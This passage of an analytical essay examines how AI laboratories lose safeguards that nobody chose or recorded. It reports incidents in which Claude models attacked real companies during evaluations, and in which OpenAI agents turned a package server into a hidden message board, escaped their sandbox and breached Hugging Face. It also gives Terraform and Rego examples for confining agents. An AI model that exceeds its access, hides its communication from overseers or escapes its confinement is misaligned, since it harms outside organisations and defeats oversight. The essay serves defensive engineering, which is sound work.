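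Mythos Preview could also have learned to keep harmful content out of its reasoning without the leak, because Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from older ones, and the oldest models in that line had some incentive to keep such content out. This makes the damage from the 8% harder to measure, and fixing the leak would not make the reasoning fully trustworthy.

Anthropic judged that the errors it had found in training, monitoring, evaluation and security posed no significant safety risk with a model of this ability, but said they showed "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". That criticism seems right even if the leak had no effect, because the company had trained three models believing, without verifying, that reward code could not read their reasoning. Researchers have since proposed ways to verify this that take fairly few resources.

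### Internet access in evaluations with Irregular

The company Irregular builds cybersecurity evaluations for AI laboratories. Anthropic used Irregular's test environments for capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and a misconfiguration that neither knew about.

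Three models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its name with the exercise's fictional target. In four separate runs it extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public index. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further into that company's systems.
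- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

When Anthropic contacted two of the organisations, neither had noticed anything. It was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

Anthropic had written that the machines were offline when they were actually online, whereas in the speed-testing cluster described earlier, the machines were offline but nobody had documented it. The false statement in the prompt also gave Claude grounds to treat real systems as simulated parts of the exercise, which it repeatedly did in its reasoning. Anthropic now asks its partners to phrase such limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured.

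On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. This prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 past evaluation runs, and the review exposed the fault, which no routine check had caught. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and had identified the three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. Its later assessment of the models' behaviour found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the first search had missed. This one involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The fault, or a series of similar ones, had gone unnoticed for about six months. Irregular had built all four environments.

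The records needed to find it had existed throughout that time. Each run behind the four incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for a live monitor to have raised an alarm. Anthropic says it could have helped to test every path to the internet before an evaluation, watch the logs as it ran, and read the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly afterwards. In its August post, the company concedes that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

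In a large security programme that same spring, Anthropic had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, a protection that the test machines lacked. But Anthropic largely overlooked evaluations in this programme, especially those that ran on other companies' machines. Each of the two organisations involved could reasonably have assumed that the other was responsible for the safeguard.

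The configuration's share of the blame is less clear than it first seemed. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, but it withdrew that description after a fuller study. It now thinks that the models were reckless and interpreted evidence of the real internet in ways that let them carry on. When researchers re-ran parts of Mythos 5's transcript with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the machines had been offline as intended.

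### The package server at OpenAI

A disclosure about Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, prompted Anthropic's search. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents exploited several previously unknown software flaws, but they could reach that software because of how OpenAI had configured its sandboxes.

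According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026, OpenAI ran each agent in a separate container and controlled the container's network access from outside. It gave the agents access to an internal package server, Artifactory, which fetched packages for them so that they could install software without contacting public package indexes directly. This reduced the agents' direct exposure to the internet and made installation more reliable.

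Two features of the arrangement undermined the isolation. The package server needed internet access, so an agent that could make it fetch something other than a package would be online too. OpenAI had also deliberately given many workloads the same credential for the server. This let agents leave files where others could read them, although OpenAI meant most of its agents to work separately. Sharing a credential makes it harder to tell which model did what on the network, which OpenAI had wanted its controls to show.

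The problem began with tasks that the network rules had made impossible. On 12 May an agent in training needed a file that it could not download, so it left a note on the package server asking whether another agent could upload it. Other agents found and answered such notes, and agents came to use the server as a message board. They did this with the credential that OpenAI had given them, without exploiting a software flaw. By 26 May agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around missing or broken tools, which probably encouraged this behavior.

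People at OpenAI saw signs of this several times before the break-in:

1. In late May an internal team observed an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
2. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents that were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.
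3. Late on 4 July the server went down under the agents' activity. The next day responders found that someone had gained administrator access. They took the server offline and then rebuilt it, and they removed the shared credential from new workloads.

Evaluations resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents regained internet access through the package server, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised Hugging Face.

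According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Another team had seen the board nearly six weeks earlier. OpenAI has not explained why the information failed to reach the leaders and is still reviewing how it handled these signals. This kind of gap in knowledge can occur even if nobody leaves the company.

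The rebuild also wiped the message board, removing whatever the agents had shared there. This was a useful safeguard, though the responders had not rebuilt the server for that purpose. It lasted until 8 July, when agents found another way to leave messages on the server.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they then attacked OpenAI itself and read 956 secrets stored there. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without naming a culprit. OpenAI's monitoring raised a separate alarm on 19 July, and the two companies linked the incidents a day later, when some of the credentials OpenAI had found matched ones Hugging Face had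 already replaced. By then, unauthorised internet access had been occurring on and off for eight weeks.

OpenAI observes that security gaps often come from human error, from several unrelated changes that combine over days or weeks, or from someone changing a system without realising that it matters for security. It now plans to test its most important invariants continually. The observation describes drift well but only partly fits the package server, because the report identifies no change that removed an earlier protection. OpenAI had based its controls on its understanding of the threat at the time. An indirect route to the internet was a small risk when programs used the server only to install packages, but became a serious one when the programs were agents that looked for ways around obstacles.

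### Intended but unverified

Most of the safeguards in these six cases were intended, and in several cases written down, but nobody had made sure that they held when they mattered. The missing route in the running example differs because nobody had intended it as a protection. None of the six accounts names a staff departure as a cause.

Safeguards that nobody chose seldom appear in public reports, largely because a company can report the loss of a safeguard only if someone recognises it as one. People most easily recognise the protections they meant to have. If an engineer connects an idle cluster to the internet and nothing happens, the company has no incident to report. If an agent then causes harm, investigators will probably write that the cluster lacked a rule against internet access. They are less likely to discover that a gap in the routing table had previously blocked that access.

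The six cases therefore cannot show how common unrecorded safeguards are or how often laboratories lose them. They also do not allow a fair comparison between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic account for five of the six partly because they published so much detail. Axios notes that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing before release.

The table classifies each safeguard as it stood before the failure came to light. "Enforced" means software would have blocked a violation. "Tested" means someone checked the property itself before relying on it, and "owned" means a particular person or team was responsible for it. "Unclear" marks points the companies have not explained publicly.

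| Safeguard | Chosen? | Recorded? | Enforced? | Tested? | Owned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2: better-rated text earns more reward | Yes | Only in the code | No | No | Yes, by the research team |
| Claude Opus 4: training includes examples of harmful system prompts | Yes | Unclear | No | Only through the model's behaviour, before release | Unclear |
| Grok: only current instructions govern replies | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | Unclear |
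| Claude Mythos Preview: reward code cannot read the chain of thought | Yes | Yes, as company policy | No | Not effectively | Unclear |
| Irregular's environments: test machines are offline | Yes | Yes, in the prompts | No | No | Split between two firms |
| OpenAI's sandboxes: agents cannot reach the internet or one another without permission | Yes | Yes, in the design | Partly: direct access only | Not effectively | Unclear |

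## The case for putting configuration and its rules in code

In the six public cases, software did not fully enforce any of the safeguards. Advocates of putting infrastructure in code would fix this first. They want a laboratory to keep every setting in files, save all earlier versions, and have colleagues review each change before it takes effect. They also want it to write its rules about those settings so that a program can check them and reject any change that breaks one. When an engineer leaves, the laboratory loses what she remembers but keeps the files and checks, which apply equally to newcomers.

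Kief Morris's *Infrastructure as Code* (2025) gives the standard argument. Someone who sets up machines by typing commands or clicking through menus decides each time how to do it, so the results vary and contain mistakes. If the setup is in code, a team can rebuild it, get the same result every time, and read how it works. The team can also use the saved history of changes to audit a system or undo a mistake. Morris made a stronger claim in a 2020 podcast interview, also titled *Infrastructure as Code*. He said engineers no longer have to work out what ended up on each machine, because "there is no difference" between the code and the system.

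Morris also rejects slow approval, the traditional protection against careless changes. He cites surveys by DORA, a research team now part of Google, in which organisations that change their systems more often tend to have more stable systems. He thinks this is because teams leave machines unpatched and pile up workarounds when changes are slow and expensive. The surveys show a correlation, and they count a change as a failure only if it impairs a service or needs immediate correction. Giving the idle speed-testing cluster a route to the internet would do neither, so DORA would count it as a successful change.

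The argument is still a good one for the running example. If the cluster's network configuration is in a file, the team that takes over the machines can read the routes without tracking down the engineer who built the network. Adding a route means editing a line, which leaves a record of who made the change and when, and a rule can reject the edit even if nobody remembers the speed tests.

### From a file to a running cluster

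The most widely used tool for declarative infrastructure is Terraform, which has 62% of the market according to Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*. Suppose that the laboratory rents its cluster from Amazon's cloud. The part of the Terraform file that describes the network could be this short:

```
resource "aws_vpc" "speed_test" {      # a private network
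  cidr_block = "10.20.0.0/16"          # its range of addresses
}

resource "aws_route_table" "speed_test" {
  vpc_id = aws_vpc.speed_test.id
  route  = []                          # no routes out of the network
}
```

A change to the cluster then goes through six steps:

1. An engineer edits the file, which holds the desired state.
2. Terraform looks up the observed state. It keeps a list of the machines, networks and permissions that it manages, and asks the cloud provider for the current settings of each.
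3. It computes the difference between the two and prints it as a plan, for example "add one route to this table".
4. A colleague reads the edited lines and the plan, and approves or rejects them.
5. Terraform carries out the plan, so that the real network matches the file again. Engineers call this *reconciliation*.
6. From then on, a program repeats the comparison on a schedule. If the network has changed and the file has not, it raises a drift alert.

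OpenGitOps, a project involving more than 60 companies, set out a stricter version. *OpenGitOps 1.0 is finally here and why you should care* (Garfield and Rigby, 2021) lists its four principles. The desired state must be declarative, and the team must store it in versions that nobody can alter afterwards. Software must fetch it automatically, and must continuously check the running system against it and try to correct any difference. With an ordinary Terraform setup, a route that someone adds by hand can stay until the next run, but under continuous reconciliation it should soon disappear. Garfield and Rigby also warn against a file that specifies the "latest" release of a program, because the same line then produces different systems on different days and nobody can return to the earlier one. A sandbox whose file specifies the latest system image has this problem.

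Declarative infrastructure keeps something absent only if someone has specified in the code that it must be absent. In Terraform's plug-in for Amazon's cloud, the line `route = []` means that the table must have no extra routes. If the engineer omits it, Terraform ignores whatever routes exist, so a route that someone adds by hand causes no alert. The engineer in the running example never thought about internet access, so she would probably have left the line out.

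### Drift in practice

Real systems often miss Morris's aim of "no difference". *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) explains that drift can begin while the software is setting up a machine, when a bug leaves a permission half-applied without causing an error message. Later causes include automatic updates and changes that engineers make by hand. Yang and colleagues interviewed a major cloud provider and learned that engineers commonly bypass the code to fix an urgent fault, to try out settings quickly while tuning performance, or to switch on extra logging while they look for a bug. These changes cause drift because nobody copies them back into the file afterwards.

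Terraform treats its configuration file as the correct state, so its next run reverses changes made by hand. A laboratory wants this if someone has opened a route by hand, but the same behavior can remove a safeguard. For example, an engineer on night duty might see an agent misusing a shared server and cut the cluster's connection to it through the provider's web page. If the engineer doesn't also update the file, the next routine run restores the connection.

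Terraform also compares only the resources on its own list, so a new section of the network that someone creates through the web page never appears in the computed difference.

Yang and colleagues built NSync, which closes this gap by reading the provider's log, where every change appears whichever tool made it. A language model infers from the log what the engineer was trying to do, then writes a matching edit to the file. The researchers introduced 372 cases of drift into five real Terraform projects. NSync produced a correct edit in at least one of three attempts in 97% of cases, compared with 71% for a standard Claude agent. With a single attempt, the figures were 80% and 49%. NSync would have preserved the night engineer's safeguard, but it would also add a careless route to the official configuration unless a reviewer objected, because the test counts an edit as correct if it matches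 what someone did.

The alternative is to alert people and let them decide, but then they face a long list of mostly harmless changes. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, tested a filter that ranks changes by the type of setting involved. The test made 62 changes to an environment of 847 resources. Eight affected security and 34 were routine capacity adjustments. Terraform on its own reported all 62. The filter cut the list to 17, a 73% reduction, and kept seven of the eight security changes. The paper gives this as 94%, but seven of eight is 87.5%, and eight changes are too few for a reliable rate.

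The filter puts rules about network traffic in its top tier, so it would probably flag a new route. But it gives a route to the internet the same rank on a web server, where it is normal, as on a cluster that runs agents, where it is dangerous. Bhagvanthakur leaves adjusting severity to the environment for future work. A more basic problem was that only 20% of the sets of files could be scanned at first, because other files were missing. A fix raised this to 85%. A laboratory with the same result would have to treat a failed scan as an alarm, or about one system in seven would go unchecked.

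Abuzakuk and colleagues had AI agents check running systems against their specifications. Monitoring tools can fail without an error message, so an empty log can mean either that no machine tried to connect or that the log is broken. The researchers therefore required the agents to check each property with two different tools before reaching a conclusion. On a benchmark of faults in cloud systems, this design solved 43.8% of tasks, compared with 28% for a standard single agent. When the researchers made one tool silently return nothing, the figures were 50.0% and 27.3%. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025. Current models would presumably do better, but checking twice is still sensible with them.

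### Rules that a program can check

A declaration protects the cluster from changes that bypass the file, but not from an engineer who edits the file in good faith, for instance to make all the laboratory's clusters alike. Policy as code adds limits on what the file may contain.

Open Policy Agent, or OPA, is a free program for this purpose. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, OPA reads rules in a language called Rego, takes a description of a request in JSON (a common text format for structured data), and returns a decision. It is independent of the system that asks, so many systems can share one set of rules. Terraform can export its plan as JSON, which lets OPA examine a change before it happens. A rule against internet routes might read:

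```
package test_cluster

deny contains msg if {
  some item in input.resource_changes
  item.type == "aws_route_table"
  some route in item.change.after.route
  route.cidr_block == "0.0.0.0/0"
  msg := sprintf("%v would have a route to the internet", [item.address])
}
```

The rule checks the route tables in the planned changes for a route to `0.0.0.0/0`, which stands for every address on the internet. If it finds one, it returns a refusal that names the table. The laboratory must set up its deployment system to stop when OPA returns a refusal, because OPA does not block deployments itself.

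A team can run such a rule at several points. If it runs when an engineer proposes an edit, she learns of any problem within minutes, but it misses changes that people make by hand. Kubernetes, the standard system for running containers on many machines, can check every request against the rule before accepting it, including commands that someone types directly. A periodic check of the running system catches problems that the other two miss. Once the rule exists, the checks take little work to add, so a team can use all three.

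The rule above forbids one thing and permits everything else. Under *denial by default*, the rule would list the permitted destinations and refuse all others, including routes its author never imagined. Kubernetes does the opposite, letting any container contact any other until someone writes a network policy. In *Inside Job*, Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2025) installed 287 open-source Kubernetes applications from six organisations and found that 241 either had no network policy or came with it switched off. When they switched on the policies in the 101 applications that included them, wrongly configured parts were still reachable in 18. Network policies also have no effect on a container attached directly to its host machine's network, which people sometimes do for speed, including for machine learning. These findings concern traffic inside a cluster, but a laboratory that relied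 on such a policy to confine an agent would face the same gap.

Denial by default needs a way to grant exceptions, because agents sometimes need a connection. An engineer can add an entry to an exception list with the source, the destination, a reason, the names of two approvers and an expiry date. The rule accepts the connection only if the entry is complete and the date has not passed. After that date the next check fails, and whoever then runs the cluster has to decide whether agents still need the connection, which is useful when the person who requested it has left. The expiry date works only if the rule also runs on the live system, since a check on new changes will not close an existing connection.

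With two-person approval, the repository accepts a change only after two people have agreed to it. The rules need this protection even more than the settings do, because otherwise an engineer whose route OPA rejects could delete the rule in the same edit. A second approver is a good defence against slips and against one malicious insider, but a weak one when neither person knows what a setting does, as when an OpenSSL developer agreed to the change that made Debian's keys guessable.

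### An indirect path that the rule misses

Suppose that the team testing agents wants them to install software libraries. It connects the cluster to the network where the laboratory keeps its package server, and adds a route to `10.30.0.0/16`, a range of internal addresses. The rule looks for `0.0.0.0/0`, doesn't find it, and returns no refusal. But the package server has internet access, and an agent may be able to get online through it, as agents did at OpenAI. The path has two links:

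test cluster → package server → internet

Each link is acceptable by itself. The cluster may contact an internal server, and a package server may contact the internet. The rule checks one route at a time, so it can't verify the invariant "no test machine can reach the internet", which depends on the whole path.

A deny-by-default rule would have blocked the new route at first. The team would then have requested an exception and given an honest reason, and two sensible reviewers would probably have granted it.

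A better rule would calculate what the test cluster can reach. It would treat every network and service as a point and every permitted connection as an arrow, and refuse any change that allows a path from the cluster to the internet. Rego has a built-in function for this calculation. The result could still be wrong if an arrow is missing, and the one from the package server to the internet may be in files that another team maintains. A Terraform plan also doesn't describe the package server's own software, which determines whether the server fetches only approved packages or anything an agent asks for. A strict version of the rule would therefore refuse any package server with internet access. The team could satisfy it by copying approved packages to an offline server in advance, though this would cause some delay whenever an agent needed a new one.

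*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* identifies a related weakness in typical access rules, which combine facts about the user, the device and the resource but have no field for the action. An agent that downloads a library and an agent that leaves a message for another agent may use the same credential on the same server, so the rules treat them alike.

### What studies of infrastructure code have found

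Morris counts visibility as one of the main benefits of code, but it helps only if people look at the code. For *The Seven Sins*, the best-known early study, Rahman, Parnin and Williams (2019) read 1,726 infrastructure scripts and identified seven recurring security weaknesses, such as passwords written directly into the file. Their tool for finding these weaknesses reported 21,201 cases, including 1,326 passwords, in 15,232 scripts from 293 public repositories. The researchers sent the owners reports on 1,000 random cases and received 212 replies, and in 148 of these the owners agreed to a fix. Secrets such as passwords stayed in the publicly readable files for a median of 20 months, and in one case for 98.

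The total is probably much too high. Reis, Abreu and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Practitioners' Feedback to Improve a Security Linter*, ran the same tool on a larger set of projects and asked the maintainers about its warnings. Only 28% were right, compared with the 99% reported in the original paper. The 28% comes from only 33 clear answers, but two of the researchers also checked 502 warnings themselves and accepted only 55% to 64%, depending on how they drew the sample. The tool looked for suspicious words regardless of context. For example, it flagged a harmless checksum because "md5" is also the name of a weak method of protecting passwords. After consulting 131 practitioners, Reis and colleagues raised the precision of a revised tool to 83%. False alarms waste engineers' time and also lead them to distrust the tool and stop reading its warnings.

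Rahman's seven weaknesses later became nine, and new checking tools such as *IntelliSA* (2026) still build on them. A program can recognise all nine without knowing what a system is for. For example, a password in a file is a bad idea almost anywhere. But judging an empty list of routes requires knowing that agents run on the cluster, so no general-purpose list of weaknesses can cover the loss of that setting.

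Configuration code also spreads mistakes as easily as good settings. *Detecting and Characterizing Propagation of Security Weaknesses in Puppet-based Infrastructure Management* found that a single weakness could spread to as many as 35 resources. A wrong line in a template that a laboratory uses for all its clusters would spread in the same way.

There is less evidence on policy as code. *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects* (Foalem, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) searched public code on GitHub for nine policy tools and kept the 399 repositories that were active in 2024 and had attracted some interest. OPA appeared in 29% of them, more than any other tool. In a sample of 373 policy files, about 65% dealt with security, a category that includes network rules. But 37% of the repositories were tutorials, examples and other documentation. Only six were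 for running machine learning systems, and one more was an AI research project. These counts suggest that a laboratory looking for published examples would find few, but they can't be used to estimate how many AI laboratories use such rules, because the laboratories keep most of their infrastructure private.

A configuration can also pass a rule and still be unsafe. In *TerraProbe*, Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026) gave three language models Terraform files with a security warning from a checking tool and asked for a minimal repair. The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, removed the warning in 83% of 96 attempts. But of the 14 repairs to real-world files for which the researchers could compare Terraform's plans before and after, 10 left the weakness in place. In one typical case, the model rearranged a permission so that the tool no longer recognised it, but the permission still applied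 to everything. The two other models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did about as badly. All three models are now old, the sample is small, and the prompt didn't explain what the warning was for. The missing explanation makes the result more relevant here, because a new engineer who sees only a failed check is in the same position and may also edit the file until the check passes.

Models that write infrastructure files from scratch cause a similar problem. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), these files may allow unrestricted network access even when the user explicitly asked for a secure setup. This strengthens the case for rules that apply no matter who or what wrote a file. The survey lists systems that enforce such rules as an open research problem.

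None of these studies follows a safeguard through a change of staff or compares teams that use declarative files and rules with teams that don't. The claim that code preserves safeguards after people leave is therefore based mostly on how the tools work.

### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

The main objection to this view is that code records a value but not its purpose. The line `route = []` looks the same whether nobody needed a route or agents must never have one. A successor can see the setting, who made it and when, and still not know whether it is safe to change.

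An outage at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, shows the problem. Its bot detection system uses a machine learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a program or a person. The model needs a *feature file*, a list of the traits it bases its estimate on. Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in its network.

A database query supplied the list by asking for the columns of a table with a certain name, without specifying which database. A second, underlying database had a table of the same name, but the query had never returned its columns because accounts could list columns only from the main database. On the morning of 18 November, engineers began to change the permissions so that accounts could see both, in order to control access more precisely (Cloudflare, 2025). The query then returned duplicates,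 and the feature file grew from about 60 features to more than 200. The software that read the file had reserved memory for at most 200 features and could not handle more, so it crashed.

The first customers saw errors at 11:28 UTC, 23 minutes after the permissions change. The engineers were updating the database in stages, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it. The network repeatedly recovered and failed, and the team at first suspected an attack. The team took more than two hours to become confident that the feature file was responsible. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all services were working by 17:06. Cloudflare called it the company's worst outage since 2019.

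The query depended on its account seeing columns from only one database. This restricted view kept the feature list short, though nobody had set it up for that purpose, much as the missing route confined the agents. The query and the limit of 200 were both in code, but neither referred to the restricted view. A rule about permissions would not have helped, because such rules normally encourage changes like this one, which made access more explicit and easier to control.

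Storing old versions let the team end the outage by replacing the bad feature file with an earlier one. It didn't help them find the cause, because the bad file resulted from a change somewhere else.

The Cloudflare outage is limited evidence about AI laboratories. It involved no loss of control over a dangerous system, and Cloudflare's account mentions no staff departure. The failure was also impossible to overlook.

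### How defenders answer the objection

Defenders reply that Cloudflare had put too little into code. Engineers can write a setting's purpose into code as a check. One line that rejected any feature list with duplicates or more than 200 entries would have stopped the bad file regardless of its cause, even if the engineer who wrote that line had left the company years earlier.

Cloudflare reached much the same conclusion after a second failure. InfoQ (2026) reported that on 5 December another configuration change affected about 28% of the applications behind its network for roughly 25 minutes. Both changes had reached the whole network within seconds, whereas Cloudflare released software in stages, with measures of success and a rollback plan. After the December outage, it announced that it would treat configuration in the same way.

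The work took until spring 2026. In its final report, Cloudflare describes a new system that releases most configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if errors rise. If a machine receives a file it cannot read, it keeps using the last good one. Engineers also wrote their assumptions down as rules in the Codex, which all engineering teams must follow. The company says much of this knowledge had previously existed only in the heads of senior engineers. Each rule is short and links to a document that explains the reason for it. AI reviewers check every code change against the rules, and a person must look at any change that seems to break one.

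This answers the objection well in Cloudflare's case. The Codex links each rule to the reason for it, so a later engineer who wants to remove the rule can find out what it is for. Cloudflare also set up emergency backup access to 18 important services and practised using it with more than 200 people, which should make improvised changes less likely.

Gradual release is less well suited to a laboratory's sandboxes. It works because a harmful change causes errors on the first few machines, and the system reacts to those errors. If the change opens a new route to the internet, the agents' jobs fail less often, so the system would classify the release as healthy and extend it to the remaining machines. The laboratory would have to monitor confinement directly, for example by attempting a test connection that is supposed to fail.

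A sandbox also needs a different fallback from Cloudflare's bot detection, which lets traffic through when no good file is available because Cloudflare's customers would rather have some bots than no website. A sandbox that cannot read its network rules should cut the connection.

Cloudflare says its new rules would have rejected the edits that caused both outages. This is believable for the November outage, because one rule forbids the exact programming shortcut that crashed the software, but Cloudflare wrote that rule after the crash. Another, broader rule requires each service to check that its inputs are in the expected state, which someone must first define. An engineer could have worked out from the feature file and the program that reads it that the file should have no duplicates and at most 200 entries. To define the expected state for the speed-testing cluster, the engineer would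 need to know that agents now run on it, which the cluster's network files don't show.

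## The case for keeping the people who know and writing down their reasons

The team that moved agents onto the speed-testing cluster knows that the agents run there. Some engineers conclude from cases like this that the most important knowledge about a system is what the people working on it understand, so a laboratory should keep those people, or at least have them teach their successors before they leave. Others think people can write down their reasons well enough for a stranger to use.

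### Naur's argument

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that programmers mainly produce their own understanding of a program, and that documents are secondary. In one of his two starting cases, a group wanted to extend another group's well-written compiler to handle a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and the original programmers' personal advice. It still proposed several major changes that ignored facilities described at length in the documentation and would have spoiled the design with patches. The original programmers spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without their guidance. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but the later programmers'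 additions had made that structure useless.

The other case was a factory-monitoring system with about 200,000 lines of code. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for years. They relied on memory and the annotated code, and could not think of any other document that would help. Programmers who ran the system at particular sites had the documentation and full guidance, yet they regularly misunderstood the documentation and had to ask the first group.

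Naur's argument runs as follows:

1. People will always want to change a program, because the activity it serves changes.
2. A programmer can usually make a given change in many ways that all produce the right output. Some fit the design and others damage it.
3. To choose well, she has to see how the new demand resembles what the program already does.
4. Nobody can reduce such resemblances to written criteria, just as nobody can do so for faces, tunes or the taste of wine.
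5. Documents therefore cannot pass on the ability to change the program well. A newcomer gets it by working closely with people who have it, much as a student learns an instrument.
6. Once the team disperses, the program may still run and give useful results, but nobody can change it intelligently. Naur called this the program's death, and he called reviving it from documents alone "strictly impossible".

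The fourth step is the doubtful one. Programs can now recognise faces, but they learned to do so from examples and not from written criteria, so that part of Naur's point still holds. However, he also says a programmer who understands a program can explain why each part is as it is, and someone can write down each of those explanations. But nobody can write down in advance the answer to every question that a later change may raise. The engineer who built the speed-testing cluster, for example, had no reason to discuss agents.

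One clear counterexample would refute Naur's claim that revival is "strictly impossible". Researchers could give a competent new team only the code and documents, ask for a series of changes, and have the original programmers judge the changes without knowing who made them. If the new team damaged the design no more often than a team the original programmers had taught, Naur would be wrong. An AI model could play the new team, which would make the experiment fairly cheap. The Fogbank engineers, who restored a process after most of the original staff had gone, come close to a counterexample outside software. But their trouble fits Naur's weaker claim, in the same passage, that revival is costly and may produce an understanding different from the original.

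Naur's evidence is thin. The second group got the compiler it wanted, but it had advice, so its success doesn't show whether documents alone would have been enough. The compiler's later decay is more relevant, but programs also decay under their original teams, and Naur offers no comparison. The cases do show that skilled, motivated people can have the right document and still miss its point. *Programming as Theory Building* (2016), a blog post named after Naur's essay, calls his account directly relevant to most research software, which includes much of the code AI laboratories use for training and testing.

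Naur's recommendation would be expensive for laboratories. He wanted programmers to have permanent positions and the status of engineers or lawyers, because he thought a company that treats programmers as replaceable loses its main product whenever it replaces one.

### Decision records

The more moderate view has become standard advice. According to van Heesch, Avgeriou and Hilliard, older guidance mentioned documenting decisions and their rationale but gave little detail on how to do it. In 2004 Jan Bosch argued that engineers should document a system's architecture as a set of decisions, and an international standard for describing architectures later included the idea. The practical reason for recording the rationale, according to the documentation template arc42, is that a team can often see from its code what it decided but not why.

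Michael Nygard's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (Cognitect, 2011) gave decision records their usual form. He wrote that a newcomer who finds a puzzling decision without its reasons can only blindly accept it or blindly change it. A team that accepts too many such decisions becomes afraid to change anything, but changing them may do damage that the team doesn't notice, for instance because a decision supported a requirement that nobody has tested yet. Confining agents could easily be such a requirement.

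Nygard's decision record has five parts: title, context, decision, status and consequences, including unwelcome ones. It is one or two pages long, written in full sentences for a future developer, and kept in the same repository as the code. If the team reverses a decision, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded. Fowler, in *Architecture Decision Record*, advises keeping the record to a single page and linking to any longer material.

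For the running example, the team that took over the cluster could have written this:

> **Record 47: No path from the agent test cluster to the internet.** *Date:* 14 September 2026. *Status:* Accepted. Supersedes record 12, "Network for speed tests". *Context:* We took over this cluster from the speed-testing team and now run AI agents on it. The agents can run any command. The cluster has no internet route because the speed tests read only local files. The missing route was not meant to confine agents, but it is the only thing that stops them from contacting outside machines. *Decision:* We will allow no path from this cluster to the internet, either directly or through another server, while agents run here. *Consequences:* Agents cannot install packages, so we must copy approved ones to local disks before each run. Some tasks will take longer to prepare and a few will be impossible. Every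 night a test program will try to reach the internet, and if it succeeds we will stop all jobs. Anyone who wants to configure this cluster like the others must move the agents first. Dana Reyes owns this safeguard and Tom Okafor is her deputy.

The reason given in record 12, the earlier one, would have been that the speed tests needed no downloads. That reason later expired and a more important one replaced it, but the cluster still had no route. Nygard's statuses cover whether a decision is proposed, accepted or reversed, and nobody had reversed this one, so record 12 would correctly have kept the status "accepted". A team therefore needs to reread a system's records when the system gets a new use, as well as when somebody wants to change a setting.

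Most of the evidence that records work comes from people who like them. Nygard had used the format for a little over three months, during which six to ten developers rotated through the projects, and all told him they appreciated the context. Runde and Keeling describe the problem that led their team at IBM to adopt it. Runde spent his first two months there chasing people by chat, email and phone to find out what the team could and couldn't build. These accounts make it believable that records save newcomers time, but they don't measure whether records prevent harmful changes.

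A common objection is that documents go stale. Nygard agreed that nobody keeps large documents up to date or reads them, and claimed only that small ones have a chance. Unlike a manual, a dated record stays true as an account of what the team thought that day, but an engineer about to add a route needs to know what is true now. Chen and Barolak point out in *Knowledge Sharing*, a chapter from a book about software engineering at Google, that a human expert can judge whether a document is still relevant, which a reader can't tell from the document alone. The nightly test in record 47 partly fills this gap, because someone has to look at the record again if the test fails to run or gives the wrong result.

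People can also follow the form without recording much. RKE2, a project that packages Kubernetes, has a first record, *Record architecture decisions* (2022), with all of Nygard's sections, but its "Consequences" section only refers readers to Nygard's article and a tool. That is harmless for a decision to start keeping records, but a record of a network setting written the same way would be useless.

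The more serious objection is that nobody can record a safeguard they don't know they have. The new team can write Record 47 only if it notices that the missing route confines its agents. In the original story, the agent's connection failed and nobody investigated. A decision record preserves only what someone already knows, so the team has to learn of the safeguard some other way.

### Chesterton's fence

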